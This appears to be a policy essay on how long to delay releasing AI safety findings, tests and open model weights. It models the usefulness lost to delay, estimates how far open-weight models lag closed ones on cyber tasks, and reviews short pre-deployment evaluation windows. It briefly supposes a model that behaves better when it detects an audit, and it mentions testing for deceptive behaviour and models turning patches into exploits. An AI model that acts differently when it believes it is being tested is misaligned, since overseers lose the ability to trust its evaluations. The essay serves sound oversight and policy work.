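The following model is only an illustration. Assume that the amount of good a result does each month halves every h months, starting on the day the team finishes it. If release comes d months later, a share 1 − 2^(−d/h) of the result's lifetime usefulness falls within the delay. The people with early access capture a share s of that, and the rest is lost:

lost share = (1 − s)(1 − 2^(−d/h))

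If early users capture half the usefulness (s = 0.5), the losses are as follows.

| Delay | h = 4 months | h = 12 months | h = 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20% | 8% | 4% |
| 6 months | 32% | 15% | 8% |
| 12 months | 44% | 25% | 15% |

Delay reduces a result's usefulness most in the early months. With h = 4, a result loses 20% of its usefulness in the first three months, but only another 11% in the last six months of a year's delay. The longer a result is withheld, the less anyone gains by releasing it, so withheld results are easy to forget.

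The choice of early users can matter more than the length of the delay. If Project Glasswing's partners mostly repair software everybody uses, s might be 0.9, and a six-month delay with h = 4 would lose about 6%. If they mostly protect themselves, s might be 0.1, and the same delay would lose 58%.

Delay is worthwhile only if the harm it prevents is greater than this loss. For example, if a tool would do £10 million of good over its lifetime, with h = 4 and s = 0.5, a six-month delay would lose £3.2 million of that good. If criminals could use the tool to do £40 million of damage, the delay would have to reduce the chance of that by at least 8 percentage points to be worthwhile. With h = 24, a reduction of 2 points would be enough.

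Nobody knows h, and it can't simply be taken from a measure of AI progress, because a model that can do tasks twice as long doesn't make every safety paper half as useful. For example, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) uses a time horizon for cyber tasks, which is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would need, that a model can complete with a given reliability. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that AISI estimated in November 2025 that this horizon doubled every 8 months, then in February 2026 that it doubled every 4.7 months. Using those figures for h would raise the estimated loss from a six-month delay from 20% to 29%, even though the research itself hadn't changed.

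Some results become more useful with time. A good method for monitoring AI agents may be worth more next year, when companies run more of them. The formula also leaves out the work that other people would have built on a result and the mistakes they would have caught, so it probably understates how much is lost by delaying tools and methods.

### How soon attackers can get the same capability

A restriction stops preventing misuse once attackers can get what it protects elsewhere. The closest proxy for how long that takes is the lag between the best closed models and the best open-weight models, which anyone can download. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models had trailed by an average of four months since January. Its estimate the previous October was about three months, according to its *Open-weight models* page.

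Open-weight models seem to lag further behind closed ones on cyber tasks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag at 4 to 7 months in July 2026, down from 6 to 10 months for models from most of 2025. AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier.

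AISI also tested the models on a simulated attack on a company network of about 20 computers. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI thinks it would take an expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as a closed model almost seven months older. AISI considers this weaker evidence because it has few such simulations and their networks have no active defenders.

AISI describes the lag as preparation time for defenders. It also warned that its estimate didn't predict how soon open-weight models would match the big jumps that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. On 29 September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, an Anthropic publication, that models as capable as Mythos Preview "have now arrived", five months after Anthropic restricted access to it. They were referring to Z.ai's GLM-5.3, released in August.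 In June Anthropic had expected many other companies to need 6 to 12 months to reach this level. Z.ai is only one company, but attackers can use its model without waiting for others to catch up.

The main comparison tests whether models can build working attacks on part of the Chrome browser. Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* that GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. A difference that small could easily be due to chance. Anthropic sells closed models and has an interest in making open ones look dangerous, but Z.ai also advertised the model's cyber abilities. Even by Z.ai's own figures, GLM-5.3 is well behind Mythos 5 at building attacks, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*.

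Other recent estimates vary widely.

- Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an October analysis for Epoch AI, compared GLM-5.3 with closed models across a range of cyber tests. If the 6 to 7 months run back from the model's August release, GLM-5.3 was only at the level of January or February, before Mythos Preview.
- Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggested in November that the lag could grow to nine months, because Chinese developers were losing access to advanced chips and to the answers of American models, which they allegedly use for training.
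- On 3 December Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found a much shorter lag in general ability. The Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Claude Fable 5.1 only 64 days after Fable's release.

Raschka also gives a lag of 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, but that counts up to the day he wrote. The 64-day figure is the relevant one here because it counts up to the release of the weights, when attackers could first download the model. Raschka puts Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, at 175 days, but that doesn't make the protection last longer, since an attacker can use a Chinese model instead.

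If the true lag for some capability is five months, holding back research on it for a year prevents little misuse after the fifth month. With h = 4 and s = 0.5, the research loses 29% of its usefulness in the first five months and a further 15% in the other seven. The protection may last less than five months, because the lag starts when a closed model comes out. A team that spends three months studying that model and writing up a hazard would have only two months of protection left.

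### Why the lag is only a rough guide

Even for models, how far open ones lag behind closed ones depends on the test. The LessWrong post *how far behind are open models* found that the lag is almost twice as long on private tests as on public ones, possibly because developers have trained on the public questions. Some of the lag on private tests may arise because testers run open models through outside hosting services, which can make the models perform worse. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged GLM-5.2 similar to a closed model from December 2025 in general ability and to one from February 2026 on cyber tasks, which are lags of about six and four months. According to the newsletter Interconnects, standard tests also give models only simple tools, unlike the software people use them with.

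The lag is measured from public release, so it also leaves out models that companies keep private. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with such models, which would make the actual lag longer.

Papers and tests differ from models in more basic ways. Reproducing a leading model takes a great deal of money and computing, but one person who has the same idea may be able to reproduce a trick for getting past a model's safeguards in an afternoon. If nobody else has the idea, restricting the paper could keep the trick from attackers for years, however quickly open models improve. When testers hide harmless questions to keep them out of training data, there is no misuse to delay, so the lag between leading and open models doesn't help them decide when to release the questions.

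Better models can also make it pointless to withhold the details of a hazard. Browser makers often put a security fix into their public code before the update reaches users, and the fix shows where the flaw was. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned such fixes into working attacks on six versions of Firefox, at roughly $1,000 each. This was a controlled test on a single browser, but if the result holds more widely, Anthropic's practice of waiting 30 or 45 days after a patch before publishing technical details protects users less than it used to, because attackers can work out the details from the patch. Researchers who want those details still have to wait just as long.

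### How many days evaluators get

The time outside evaluators get to examine a model before its release is often much shorter than any of these delays. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, quotes the known figures from companies' system cards and evaluators' reports. miclchen compiled the list with the help of an AI model, spot-checked it, and advises readers to check the originals.

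| Model | Released | Evaluator | Time for testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days, with an earlier version |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | About a week |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days in OpenAI's account, three weeks in METR's |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | Three weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | AISI and Apollo Research | Less than a week |
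| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | AISI | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

Under the European Union's code of practice, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most types of serious risk and most testing methods. Among the listed cases, METR came closest, receiving GPT-5 four weeks before its release. AISI had three days with Claude Opus 4.6. The list includes only cases where someone disclosed the time, so it can't show whether access periods are getting shorter. Some evaluators may also have had longer than they or the company reported.

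An evaluator can run its existing tests in a week. Suppose a team spends two days connecting its software to the model, three days running its usual tests and two days reading the results. On the last day, it notices that the model behaves better when a prompt mentions an audit. To find out whether the model is recognising tests and changing its behaviour, the team would have to write new scenarios, remove the clues and run everything again, but it only has time to report the oddity. Short access periods therefore make new risks harder to study than familiar ones. They also make it harder to retrain the model to bring out hidden abilities or to check whether a strange result recurs.

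Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, received a first version of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January and another two days later. Anthropic launched the model on 5 February, but Apollo indicated that it had less time for testing than those dates suggest. It expected that developing the experiments it needed would take significant time, so it gave no formal assessment. That was more honest than issuing a reassuring report based on the tests it could finish. CAISI, by comparison, had no launch date to meet when it assessed GLM-5.2. It completed its assessment in July, 22 days after the model became available for anyone to download.

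### Postponing the release or the findings

A longer window would let evaluators do more, but it would delay either the launch or the findings. If Apollo had started on Monday 26 January and taken 20 business days, it would have finished on 20 February. Anthropic could have postponed the launch by 15 days, losing sales and keeping a better model from its customers. Or it could have launched on time and received the findings two weeks later, too late to affect its decision to release the model.

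Safety findings that arrive after release do the least good for an open-weight model, because nobody can recall the copies. Delaying the release of weights therefore makes more sense than delaying a hosted service by the same amount.

Some developers already leave a gap between offering a model as a service and publishing its weights. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 as a service on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. In the meantime, the British and American institutes tested the model, and *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) concluded that it was well below the newest leading models on cyber tasks. Z.ai said it would hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to finish its safety work. With h = 4 and s = 0.5, a two-week delay would lose about 4% of a model's usefulness, which is a small loss for a chance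 to find a serious problem before the release becomes permanent. But evaluators need to be able to change the outcome. If the developer will publish the weights on the promised day whatever the evaluators find, the gap does little more than warn the public.

Evaluators can also start earlier, on an unfinished version, without delaying the release, as METR did with GPT-4.5. The developer may then change the model before release, so the evaluator has to repeat at least its most important tests on the final version. METR's new employee-level access at Anthropic could help, because METR's staff can prepare new tests while Anthropic is still training a model. They would then need the last few days mainly to run those tests.

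### Which outputs lose most from delay

Findings about a particular model lose the most value when publication is delayed. A score, an evaluator's report or a description of how the model misbehaves is most useful while people are deciding whether to release or buy it, which may take only weeks. Giving people inside the company early access does little for everyone else, because customers and regulators have to make their own decisions.

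A warning about a flaw that attackers could use today becomes outdated just as fast, but a short delay may lose very little, because the developer who gets the warning early can protect every user by fixing the flaw. In this case, s is close to 1 if the developer fixes the flaw and zero if the developer does nothing. After the fix, there is seldom much reason to keep delaying public release.

Software for running tests can stay useful for years, but withholding it still wastes effort because each group left out has to build its own. A delayed open-source licence avoids most of this waste by restricting only some uses. If early users get 90% of the software's usefulness and h is 12 months, a two-year restriction on competing products loses only 7.5% of the total.

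Delaying the release of hidden test questions does little harm as long as the scores come out promptly, since the public gets most of the benefit from the scores. The main drawback is that faulty questions go unnoticed for longer. Delaying general theory also does little harm if its usefulness fades slowly, over years, and nobody is waiting to build on it.

A single delay for a whole project will usually be wrong for part of it. Suppose a team tests a new model's ability to attack power grids. The team could publish the model's score before launch, withhold the successful attacks until grid operators have repaired their systems, and keep the test questions private until it retires the test. If the contract requires the team to withhold everything for twelve months, the public gets the score too late to influence the launch and may get the attacks before the repairs are finished.
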